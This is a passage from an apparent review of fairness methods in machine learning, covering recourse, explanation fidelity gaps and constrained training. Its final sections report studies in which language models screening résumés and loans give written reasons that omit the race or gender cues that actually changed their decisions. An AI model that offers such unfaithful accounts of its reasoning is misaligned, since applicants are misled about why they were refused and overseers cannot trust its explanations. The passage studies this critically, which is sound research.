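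On Adult, learned representations gave a tau of 0.002 between the old and new rankings of women, so the two rankings were essentially unrelated. But the model was useless because it barely separated high earners from low earners within either sex and gave only 0.5% of people a favourable prediction. Goethals and colleagues used the method's default settings, whereas Krco and colleagues tuned it on the same dataset and got a working model. There is also no baseline correlation for retraining without a constraint.

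Goethals and colleagues prove that reranking makes sense only if the original data were biased unevenly within a group, for example if reviewers undervalue women only when they work in machine learning. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) concludes that when a fair model reranks people, the usual assumptions about how bias arises must be false. But a model can also rerank people because it is wrong, as the failed model above did.

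An engineer who chooses a method that changes the ranking within a group should therefore be able to say which members the old ranking treated unfairly. Otherwise, a woman who falls behind a weaker female candidate can learn which features lowered her score but not why they should have lowered it.

### Two fair rules and two reasons

Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants have a steady job and savings. Each group has 100 applicants:

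| Applicant has | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 90% | 20 | 40 |
| Job only | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Savings only | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Neither | 20% | 20 | 40 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, which means anyone with a job or savings. It approves 80 people in A and 60 in B. Now the lender has to reach exact parity with one rule for everybody, without using Z or a lottery. Two rules tie for the highest accuracy:

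| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected correct decisions, of 200 | What would have reversed a refusal for someone with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job or savings | 80 | 60 | 150 | Getting a job, or building up savings |
| A job | 50 | 50 | 142 | Getting a job |
| Savings | 50 | 50 | 142 | Building up savings |

An applicant who meets neither the savings condition nor the job condition is refused under all three rules. Before the constraint, she could have qualified by meeting either condition. Afterwards only one counts, and accuracy and parity don't determine which one the lender uses. Each constrained rule gives her a true counterfactual explanation, but acting on it would not get her approved under the other. If the lender tells her to save and then switches to the job rule a year later, her savings will not qualify her.

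Advice of this kind is reliable only while the model stays stable. A lender that regularly retrains its model with a method as unstable as exponentiated gradient was on the Adult dataset could easily invalidate advice it has already given.

### The cost of acting on the advice

Recourse is a refused person's ability to reverse the decision by changing something about herself. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) defines the fairness of recourse by the difference between groups in the average effort it takes. Two groups can satisfy demographic parity, with equal refusal rates, while the refused members of one are much further from approval. For this reason, *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) calls recourse "orthogonal" to the usual fairness criteria.

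Few experiments test how fairness methods affect explanations. In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation on Credit Scoring*, Ma, Fabian and Lessmann (2025) used several real datasets to compare methods that act on data, training and outputs. No method was best on accuracy, fairness and explanation quality together, and some improved fairness but reduced explanation quality. The paper is a conference abstract without figures, so it doesn't show how large the reductions were.

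Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, generated 3,357 counterfactual explanations for refused people, using four credit datasets and Adult, three kinds of model and three ways of searching for counterfactuals. For each group, they measured the average distance between a refused person and their counterfactual, then recorded how much larger it was for the disadvantaged group. This excess averaged 0.0076 without any fairness method, 0.0121 after reweighting the training data, and 0.0125 after resampling to balance the groups.

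The distance used here is Gower's, which averages the change over all features, with each numerical change measured as a fraction of that feature's range. In a dataset with 20 features, the increase under reweighting amounts to changing one feature by an extra 9% of its range. That could be easy for one feature and hard for another, and the distance doesn't account for the difference.

Preferential resampling, which duplicates or drops cases near the decision boundary, scored better on two other measures, the number of features to change and how far past the cut-off the counterfactual lands. Cavus and Yardimci recommend it, but the differences between methods on these two measures were far from statistically significant (p = 0.71 and 0.58, against 0.0016 for distance). On Adult, preferential resampling also brought approval rates close to parity by overcorrecting on another criterion, making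 women who actually had high incomes 61% to 77% more likely than men who did to get a favourable prediction.

Cavus and Yardimci suggest that reweighting moves the decision boundary into regions with few people from the disadvantaged group, which makes counterfactuals more distant. A simpler explanation is that the constraint changes who is refused. Suppose three women fall 1, 2 and 9 points below a cut-off, an average of 4. If the lender lowers the cut-off for women by 2 points, the first two get loans and the third is 7 points short. The average distance among refused women rises from 4 to 7, although every woman is better off. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare distances for the same people before and after the constraint.

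Another weakness of the measure is that it records zero whenever the advantaged group faces the higher cost, so random differences in favor of the disadvantaged group never offset those against it. The average excess would be above zero even if the groups' true costs were equal, especially on the German credit data, where the test set included only 14 refused people from the disadvantaged group.

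The search method also affected the burden on disadvantaged groups. One method, which looks for the most similar real person whom the model approved, placed significantly larger extra burdens on these groups. An evolutionary search, which can construct profiles that match no real person, brought the excess distance close to zero. A lender can therefore change the advice, and how fairly the burden of following it is distributed, without changing the model or any decision.

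### Choosing a model for its reasons

Defenders of fairness constraints can reply that multiplicity exists without them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that equally accurate models disagree most near the decision boundary and disproportionately about people from minority groups. A lender that applies no fairness constraint also has to pick one model from many, and usually does so without looking at the alternatives.

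Multiplicity can be useful, because a lender with several equally good models can choose among them on other grounds. Researchers already search such sets for less discriminatory models, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes, and they could also search for models that yield better reasons for applicants. In the loan example, the lender might prefer the savings rule if its applicants find it easier to save than to get a steady job.

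Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, provide some evidence that a model can give similar people much more similar reasons with little loss in predictive performance. They matched people in the German credit data with someone of the other sex who had similar finances and the same repayment outcome, then compared their feature attributions. Under three common fairness methods, about 90% of people got the same decision as their match but for substantially different reasons, compared with 68% for an unconstrained network. The share fell to 17% for a network trained to give matched people similar reasons. That network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.815, against 0.826 for the unconstrained network, though its ranking of applicants was somewhat less accurate.

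The rise from 68% to 90% came mainly from the three fairness methods giving more matched people the same decision. Under the unconstrained network, 68% of people differed from their match only in reasons, and about another 24% differed in both decision and reasons. Reasons therefore already differed for over 90% of people, so the rise doesn't mean that the methods made reasons less consistent. Matched people also differ in features other than sex, so some difference in their attributions is legitimate.

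The reply therefore holds for a lender that looks for better reasons and states in advance what counts as better. A lender could also search for the model whose refusal letters are least likely to draw complaints, and an applicant who sees only her own letter couldn't tell which search the lender had run. The lender also can't choose the reasons separately from the decisions. The job rule and the savings rule disagree about 80 of the 200 applicants, so choosing the better explanation for the person with neither a job nor savings also decides which 40 of those 80 get a loan.

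## Experiments on explanation quality across groups and on training that constrains explanations

A lender can satisfy a fairness constraint, choose its model carefully, and still give one group less accurate explanations than another. When the explanations come from a simple model that approximates the lender's, the approximation may be closer for some groups than for others. Researchers have measured these differences, and several teams have trained models with added requirements on their explanations.

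### Fidelity gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues compared fidelity between groups on four datasets: census incomes (Adult), law students' bar-exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. The protected attribute was sex for incomes and intensive care, and race for the other two. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network on half of the records, fitted the explanations on another 30%, and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

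The experiments used four explanation methods. A shallow decision tree and an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, each imitated the whole system. SHAP and LIME explained the system's output for one person at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the person's record, runs the system on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the real record.

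Balagopalan and colleagues report that explanation fidelity differs by up to 7% between groups and is up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 21% figure comes from LIME explanations of the neural network trained on bar-exam data. Their detailed results include a between-group gap well above 7%, with LIME matching the census network's decisions 20.6 percentage points more often for one sex than for the other. The gaps for logistic regression were at most 4.5 points, probably because a simple model can imitate logistic regression more easily than a neural network.

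The census explanations were worse for men. Fidelity for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below the other sex. The average was therefore a third of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, as it would be if the better-served sex made up a third of the people, and about a third of the people in this dataset are women. The gap may arise partly because models trained on these data rarely predict a high income for a woman. An imitation that always predicted a low income would have agreed with Krco and colleagues' network on 91% of women but only 72% of men.

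Explanations can be accurate about parity despite a large fidelity gap if the groups' average errors are similar. For the census network, these averages differed by only 0.8 points because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled. However, an individual man's explanation may still describe the wrong decision.

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because SHAP values always add up to the model's exact output. Gaps appeared when the explanation used only some features, and they tended to grow as it used fewer. This matters for refusal letters, which usually give only a few reasons.

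Besides fidelity, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compares groups on stability (whether repeated requests produce similar explanations) and sparsity (how few features an explanation uses). It does not treat unequal sparsity as a problem in itself, which seems right, since one group's decisions may depend on fewer features.

To estimate the practical effect of fidelity gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. Larger gaps made the officer's decisions less accurate for one sex than for the other, and the researchers estimated that this would cause over 200 wrong decisions a year among 60,000 applicants. But they based the officer's reactions to explanations on experiments with a different task, so the simulation assumes rather than tests that bad explanations mislead people.

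### Fairer models and retrained explanations

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether making the explained model fairer would remove the gaps. They retrained the bar-exam and intensive-care networks with adversarial debiasing, which lowered the demographic parity gap from 14% to 9% and from 2% to 0.6%, respectively. The table shows the fidelity gaps between groups before and after retraining, in percentage points. "Decisions" is the share of the network's decisions that the imitation matches. "Ranking" is how well the imitation's scores separate people with a favourable prediction from the rest.

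| Data and imitation | Gap in decisions | Gap in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| Bar exam, decision tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| Intensive care, additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| Intensive care, decision tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |

After debiasing, the imitations matched the network's decisions more evenly across groups, but the trees' ranking gaps did not shrink (they grew by about as much as they vary between runs). Some of the improvement on the bar-exam data may also have come from the network becoming less useful. Debiasing reduced its performance, and pushing the parity gap down to about 1% made it predict a pass for over 99% of students, which is easy to imitate for every group.

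The researchers then kept the networks fixed and retrained the explanations. For LIME, they used Just Train Twice, which fits the linear model, finds the cases it gets wrong, and fits it again with those cases weighted more heavily. With neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points could remain. It made no difference on the reoffending data. For the decision trees, they copied records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This mostly did not help, and it substantially widened the gap for the intensive-care logistic regression.

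### Simulated causes of the gaps

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people and changed one property of the data at a time to look for causes of the disparities. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without Z as an input, and measured how much more often LIME matched the model's decisions in one group than in the other.

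- **Few training cases.** Cutting the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 50% to 5% never produced a gap above 1.6 points.
- **Unrepresentative training cases.** When the training data covered only 20% of the disadvantaged group's range on one feature, the gap reached 4.5 points for a network that used Z. With full coverage it was 0.2.
- **A missing feature.** Leaving out a feature with a strong effect on the outcome raised a network's gap from 0.1 to 1.6 points.
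- **Different relationships in the two groups.** This had by far the largest effect, with a gap of 27.6 points for a network without Z and 5.9 for one with it.

In the last simulation, one feature raised the advantaged group's chance of a favourable outcome in every setting. In the most extreme setting, its effect on the other group was negative and three times as steep. The other features predicted a person's group almost perfectly, so a network without Z could still learn a different rule for each group. LIME's linear model probably couldn't capture the change from one rule to the other. LIME might have the same trouble with a network trained for parity without Z, which also has to infer group membership from other features, but Mhasawade and colleagues did not test constrained models.

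They also measured gaps on the Adult data, which provides an independent check on Balagopalan and colleagues' result. LIME again matched a neural network's decisions less often for men, but the gap was about 7 to 8 points, compared with the 20.6 that Balagopalan and colleagues found. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the network and set up LIME.

Some of the simulated effects reversed on the Adult data. Giving the network Z narrowed the gap in the simulation with different relationships, but widened it from 6.7 to 7.8 points on Adult. Leaving out a relevant feature had widened the gap in the simulation, but leaving out nationality narrowed it here from 8.3 to 7.0. The simulations show that these properties can cause fidelity gaps, but not which of them causes the gap on Adult.

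### Averaging the model over Z

Retraining the explanation can make it more accurate, but an accurate explanation may still list a proxy as a reason. Grabowicz and colleagues change the model instead. In their example, some clerks have set interest rates by a discriminatory rule:

interest rate = base rate − salary − race,

where salary is relative to the average and race is positive for White applicants and negative for others. The lender also records zip codes, with positive values for wealthy areas, but the clerks ignored them.

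Suppose the lender drops race and trains a model on the clerks' decisions. If zip code has a correlation of r with race, salary is unrelated to both, and all three have the same spread, least squares gives

interest rate = base rate − salary − r × zip code.

The model was trained on the decisions of clerks who never looked at an address, yet it learned redlining, the practice of charging people more or refusing them because of where they live.

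The marginal interventional mixture avoids this by keeping race during training. The lender fits the full model, which correctly assigns the discrimination to race and gives zip code no weight. The lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's race. It runs the model once for each possible race and averages the results, weighting each race by its share of the population.

To put numbers on this, let the base rate be 8%, let race be +1 or −1 in equally large groups, and let r be 0.5. Two applicants have average salaries and live in the same poor area, with a zip code value of −1:

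| Rule | Non-White applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating clerk | 9% | 7% |
| Model trained without race | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Interventional mixture | 8% | 8% |

The model trained without race treats the two applicants alike but charges both an extra half point for their address, and an accurate explanation would have to include that increase. Under the mixture, salary is the only feature that can affect the rate.

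Grabowicz and colleagues prove that the mixture preserves the combined influence of all features other than Z, as measured by both SHAP and a simpler method that randomly changes the features. They don't prove that it preserves each feature's separate influence, but in their experiments it did so about as well as versions trained for that purpose.

One could instead set everyone's race to a single reference value. Treating everyone as White would give both applicants 7%. In the linear case, this shifts every prediction by the same amount relative to averaging, so the ranking stays the same, but the squared error rises by the square of that amount. Averaging avoids the extra error and the need to pick a reference group.

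The mixture doesn't aim for parity, and it takes the other features as given. Suppose employers also discriminate, so that salary equals skill plus race. Two equally skilled applicants of different races would then pay 9% and 7% interest under the mixture, because it preserves the influence of salary. Grabowicz and colleagues would apply the method twice, first predicting salary from skill and race and averaging out race, then doing the same for the interest rate. Both applicants would pay 8%, but the lender needs data on skill and has to know that discrimination affected the salaries.

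The method also depends on the full model being accurate for combinations it has rarely seen. If almost no White applicants live in a certain zip code, the model has little data to support the rate it would give a White applicant there. The more accurately zip code predicts race, the harder it is to separate their effects.

### Joint training for accuracy, outcomes and explanations

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, try to make explanations equally good for both groups. They compare the quality of explanations rather than the attributions themselves, because people's explanations naturally differ and judging which differences are unfair takes expert knowledge. They call this quality fidelity, though they use the word in a different sense. An explanation has high fidelity if hiding the feature it ranks first turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

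Two measures compare explanation quality between groups. The first compares the share of each group among the people with the best explanations. The second compares the average quality of those explanations between the groups.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The network turns each person's features into an internal representation and makes a prediction.
2. An explanation method finds the most important feature for each person.
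3. The network processes each record again with that feature hidden.
4. The training adjusts the network to reduce prediction error + λ × (distance between the groups' representations with all features + the same distance with the top feature hidden).

The distances compare people with the same true outcome. If the network represents the two groups similarly both before and after the top feature is hidden, hiding it should affect the predictions for both groups similarly. The training does not directly minimise the gap in explanation quality.

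Zhao and colleagues compared their method with an unconstrained network and two outcome-fairness methods on four datasets. Their method had the best overall score on every dataset but was never the best on either explanation measure. The table compares it with the unconstrained network, and all gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gap in share of good explanations | Gap in average quality | Demographic parity gap |
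|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 | 39.8 → 7.2 |
| Reoffending | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 | 6.1 → 1.2 |
| Portuguese grades | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 1.0 |
| Maths grades | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 |

The gap in shares narrowed on three datasets, but the gap in average quality widened on three. Many of these changes are small compared with the variation across the five runs. The overall score combines predictive performance, outcome fairness and explanation fairness, so a model can score well without improving its explanations. On the German data, the score rose by about 29 points. Outcome fairness added about 30 and predictive performance about 4, while explanation fairness subtracted about 5.

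Even the gain in outcome fairness on the German data is doubtful. About 70% of the applicants are good risks, so a model that approved everybody would have 70% accuracy and an F1 score of 82%. The jointly trained model had 70% and 81%, and it ranked applicants less accurately than the unconstrained network. It probably approved almost everyone, which makes parity easy to reach.

The quality measure can also give a correct explanation a low score. If an applicant has both a high income and large savings, and either would be enough for a loan, hiding income doesn't change the prediction, so an explanation that correctly ranks income first scores poorly. Explanations tend to score better for people close to the cut-off, because a single feature can change the decision. A gap in scores between groups may therefore only reflect one group having more borderline cases.

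### Comparing each person with both groups' averages

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, penalize differences in the attributions themselves. They use integrated gradients, a method that explains a person's score by comparing the person with a reference point, called the baseline. Each feature's attribution is the difference between the person's value and the baseline value, multiplied by the average slope of the score with respect to that feature along a straight line from the baseline to the person. The attributions add up to the person's score minus the baseline's.

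Their method, Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients, explains each person twice. For someone who repaid, one baseline is the average repayer in group A and the other is the average repayer in group B. The two lists of attributions are rescaled to the same overall size, and the distance between them is the explanation gap. The network then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × explanation gap + λ₂ × outcome gap,

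where the outcome gap measures violations of equalized odds. The training updates the baselines as it goes but can't move them to shrink the penalty. It takes roughly 8 to 16 times as long as ordinary training, depending on how many steps it uses along each line.

Popoola and Sheppard tested the method on four datasets with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the unconstrained network's results followed by those of their method. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

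| Dataset | Explanation gap | Equalized-odds gap | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The explanation gap fell by about two-thirds or more in every case, with almost no loss in F1, and no other method reduced it nearly as much. However, the COMPAS results are suspicious. Anderson and Visweswaran's models were right about 75% of the time at predicting reoffending, so an F1 score of 0.967 suggests that one of the inputs revealed the outcome. A fairness constraint can change little in such a model, and four of the six comparison methods produced exactly the same F1 and equalized-odds gap as the new one.

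A second COMPAS experiment, which switched the penalties on and off, showed a much smaller effect than the main results. The explanation gap was 0.030 with no penalties, 0.028 with the explanation penalty alone and 0.023 with both. In the main results, the network without penalties had a gap of 0.193, over six times as large, and Popoola and Sheppard don't explain the difference. The 0.030 gap is also smaller than the 0.034 reported in the main results for the network trained with all the penalties.

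They also report that outcome fairness poorly predicts explanation fairness. Over 140 trained models, the equalized-odds gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the explanation gap. On Adult, exponentiated gradient cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.142 to 0.061 but raised the explanation gap from 0.191 to 0.245. The outcome constraint may not have caused this increase. A method that only adjusts group thresholds after training also raised the explanation gap, to 0.248, and thresholds can't change the attributions for the underlying score. The underlying models must have differed in some other way, which could also explain the result for exponentiated gradient.

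### What each method holds fixed

| Method | What it keeps the same | What can still differ between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining LIME | The model and every decision | Outcomes, and the reasons for them |
| Interventional mixture | The combined influence of all features except Z | Outcomes, if the other features differ |
| Joint training | The network's internal picture of people with the same outcome, approximately | The quality of explanations, as the results show |
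| Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients | Each person's attributions when the baseline group changes, approximately | Outcomes, unless the outcome penalty removes the difference |

Under the interventional mixture, the lender that gave time at address a weight of −0.4 to offset a gap in income would instead have kept that weight at its original value of zero and the weight of income at 1. Every explanation would list only a relevant feature, but the gap of 0.60 in average scores would remain.

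The effect of Popoola and Sheppard's penalty is easiest to see in a linear model. Before rescaling, the two attributions for feature j differ by

wⱼ × (xⱼ − average in A) − wⱼ × (xⱼ − average in B) = wⱼ × (average in B − average in A).

The person's own value cancels, so the penalty applies to every feature whose average differs between the groups among people with the same outcome. If those differences are 1.2 for time at address and 0.6 for income, the distance between the two lists is 0.60 for the unconstrained lender and 0.68 for the one that reached parity. The penalty would push the lender away from its offsetting weight, and so away from parity, unless it also reduced the weight on income. Popoola and Sheppard found no general conflict between the two goals in their experiments, but they warn that this may depend on the data.

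Rescaling can also hide a model's reliance on a proxy. If a lender scored people by zip code alone, zip code would receive all the attribution under either baseline. After rescaling, the two lists would be identical for everyone whose zip code value is above both groups' averages or below both. The explanation gap could therefore be almost zero, leaving the outcome penalty to limit the model's use of the proxy.

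### Whether attributions should be equal

Suppose most refusals in group A are due to heavy debts and most in group B to short credit histories. Accurate explanations will then differ between the groups, as they should, because the refused applicants have different problems to fix. A lender could make the explanations match only by ignoring information that predicts repayment or by misdescribing its decisions. Mougan and colleagues' definition of equal treatment requires the same distribution of attributions in both groups, so a lender whose explanations differed in this way would be unfair under that definition.

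Popoola and Sheppard's method is less demanding because, among people with the same outcome, it compares each person with herself under two baselines. But people with the same outcome can differ in relevant ways. If people who repay in group B have lower incomes than those who repay in group A, the penalty discourages the use of income even if income predicts repayment equally well in both groups.

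Equal fidelity is easier to defend because applicants in both groups have the same interest in an accurate account of the lender's reasons, whatever those are. But a lender could close a fidelity gap by making the better explanations worse, so it should also check that fidelity doesn't fall for anyone. Popoola and Sheppard add in their survey that groups may differ in how well they can understand and act on explanations, and that no existing metric measures this.

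### Better models or better scores

If researchers train a model to minimise a measure and then evaluate it with the same measure, a good result shows mainly that the optimisation worked. Popoola and Sheppard's main results have this weakness. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) also trains directly on an attribution-based fairness metric, using one synthetic and six real datasets, so an improvement in that metric would need the same caution. Zhao and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their training targeted something related to explanation quality, but the measured gaps often didn't improve.

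Scoring the trained models with a different explanation method would be a better test. If a model penalized under integrated gradients also had more even SHAP values, the improvement would be less likely to be an artefact of the baselines or the rescaling. Researchers could also use simulated data, where they know which features ought to matter. In the loan example, the interventional mixture passes such a test by recovering the rule of a clerk who considers only salary. Grabowicz and colleagues also recommend testing fairness methods on realistic simulations of discrimination.

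Two separate teams have measured fidelity gaps, but the evidence for all three training methods comes from the teams that designed them. The designers' comparisons are also narrow. Popoola and Sheppard compared their method with an unconstrained network and five methods that target outcomes, but not with joint training or the interventional mixture. A lender that wanted to constrain its explanations would therefore have little basis for choosing among the three methods.

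## Experiments with language models that decide and give reasons

In the experiments so far, a model turned a table of features into a score, and a separate method such as SHAP explained the result. An employer can instead give a language model the text of an application and ask whether to interview the applicant. Each word is then a feature and gets an attribution. Occlusion, one of the simplest attribution methods, hides a word and measures how much the output changes. Engineers can't remove Z by deleting a column, because names, pronouns and colleges carry information about it.

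A language model can also write reasons for its decisions, but these may not match what changed the decision, whereas SHAP values are computed from the model's output. Reasoning written before the answer can influence the answer but may still leave out something important.

Most of the evidence on word attributions comes from old or small models. The evidence on written reasons covers larger commercial models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

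### Fairer models and plausible words

In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) tested whether fairer models rely on words that people would consider relevant. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to infer one of five medical occupations from a biography, and to predict from the facts of a court case which human-rights article a state had violated. They considered a model fair if it performed equally well for men and women in the biographies, or for Eastern European and other states in the court cases. To measure how plausible the model's explanations were, they checked how many of the words that people had marked as relevant were also among the model's top-ranked words, or compared paragraphs instead for the court cases.

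On the biographies, the overlap was 52.0% for the ordinary model and between 45.5% and 49.4% under five fairness methods. On the court cases, it rose slightly, from 48.8% to between 49.2% and 50.5%. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent, but the methods produced hardly any fairer models on which to test this. Only one method clearly narrowed the gap between men and women (from 2.0 points to 1.0), and all of them widened the gap between states. The marked words also came from only 100 biographies.

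The result was clearer in a control experiment where the researchers kept only female nurses and psychologists and only male surgeons, dentists and physicians in the training data. The ordinary model then never correctly identified a male nurse, and the attributions showed that it counted "she" towards nurse and "he" against it. Replacing names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones largely solved the problem. On the original biographies, however, the same replacement left the widest gap between men and women of any method (4.2 points), even though it made gender much harder to infer from the model's internal state.

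### Detecting, selecting and training with word attributions

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues studied models that classify online comments as toxic or not in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025). They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3). They compared 16 variants of explanation methods, including occlusion, KernelSHAP and several that use gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's internal representation). For each comment, they recorded the largest attribution given to any word naming a group, such as "Muslim" or "women". They also swapped the group for another and measured how much the predicted probability changed, which they call individual unfairness.

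In these experiments, attributions could detect biased predictions. For comments about race, the best correlation between attribution and individual unfairness was 0.66 on BERT (with occlusion) and 0.32 on Qwen3-4B (with gradient methods). KernelSHAP's correlations were 0.21 and 0.02, respectively. A method's fidelity didn't predict how well it detected bias. Occlusion has a built-in advantage because unfairness is measured by swapping group words, and hiding a word is much like swapping it. An auditor who already knows which words to check could swap them and measure the unfairness directly.

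The direct approach also worked better for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked seven differently trained versions of BERT and four differently prompted versions of Qwen3-4B. No explanation method consistently matched a simple swap test on a separate sample, and the swap test ranked the four Qwen3 versions perfectly. Neither approach beat chance at ranking models by their gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, so an employer couldn't use these attributions to find the model closest to equalized odds.

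Attributions were more useful in training, where the researchers penalized the model for relying on group words. With attributions computed by integrated gradients, the penalty cut BERT's racial gap in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to over 3 points, even in the versions chosen to keep that gap small.

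One of the ordinary fairness methods adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. On BERT, this reduced individual unfairness for race from 3.2 points to 0.5 but raised the gap in false negative rates, a measure of group unfairness, from 10.0 to 18.5. A model can thus nearly ignore which group a comment names and still make very unequal errors, just as a lender's model can give Z zero attribution and still fail to achieve parity.

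Wang and colleagues also asked language models directly whether bias had influenced a prediction. Qwen3-4B answered yes for 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and swapping the group changed those by 0.07 points on average, compared with 2.59 for the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better on the same predictions. Those it flagged changed by 4.42 points on average, and the others by 2.35. Flagging the half with the largest gradient attributions worked best, with an average change of 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other.

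A small lending study found a similar mismatch between attributions and statements. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models predict loan repayment. Gemma-2-9B's output described a higher debt-to-income ratio as making repayment less likely, but SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the model's predictions. This description was of the feature in general, not of a particular applicant.

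### Résumé screening

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models which applicants to interview for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Since the groups had otherwise identical résumés, any gap in their interview rates was a demographic parity gap caused by the name and pronouns.

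Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. In a simple setting, this kept gaps to about 2 points or less. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's careers page made little difference.

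With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasoning first, but returned when they were also told to be highly selective (that test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet).

In the settings with significant gaps, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a factor in the written reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its longer trained reasoning, changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. None of the reasoning mentioned the applicant's race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her long experience and transferable skills outweighed a mostly military background. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had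 the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at modern technology companies. He would reasonably conclude that he needs such experience to get an interview, even though the same résumé got one under another name.

Some of the 63 decisions might have changed with any new name, so the reasoning may not have left out a racial or gender influence every time. But random changes would not consistently favour the same groups, and in this setting Black and female applicants had interview rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher.

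### Editing the model's internal representations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the numbers that a model computes internally, called activations. They ran each model on synthetic texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u. They also found the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction. During screening, they replaced every activation v with

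v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along u. If White applicants average 3 along the direction and Black applicants −1, the edit moves everyone to 1. Later steps then can't use differences along that direction, whatever the prompt contains.

On four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as Howard or Georgetown. The drop in scores on a general knowledge test ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral Small to 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

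However, the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Racial gaps in that setting were at most 11 points, so raising the acceptance rate of White applicants to that of Black applicants would add at most 5.5 points to the average. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 5.5, which still falls short of the 13.5-point rise, so the edit probably changed other decisions too.

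This edit requires access to a model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It is also meant to make the model treat identical résumés equally, so real applicant groups with different qualifications could still have unequal interview rates. The experiments tested decisions after the edit but not written reasons, so it is unclear whether the reasons became more accurate.

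### Unstated influences on hiring, loans and admissions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) examined both the decisions and the stated reasons of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested details that might affect decisions, then wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one detail. The researchers call a detail an unverbalized bias if it significantly shifts acceptance rates and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

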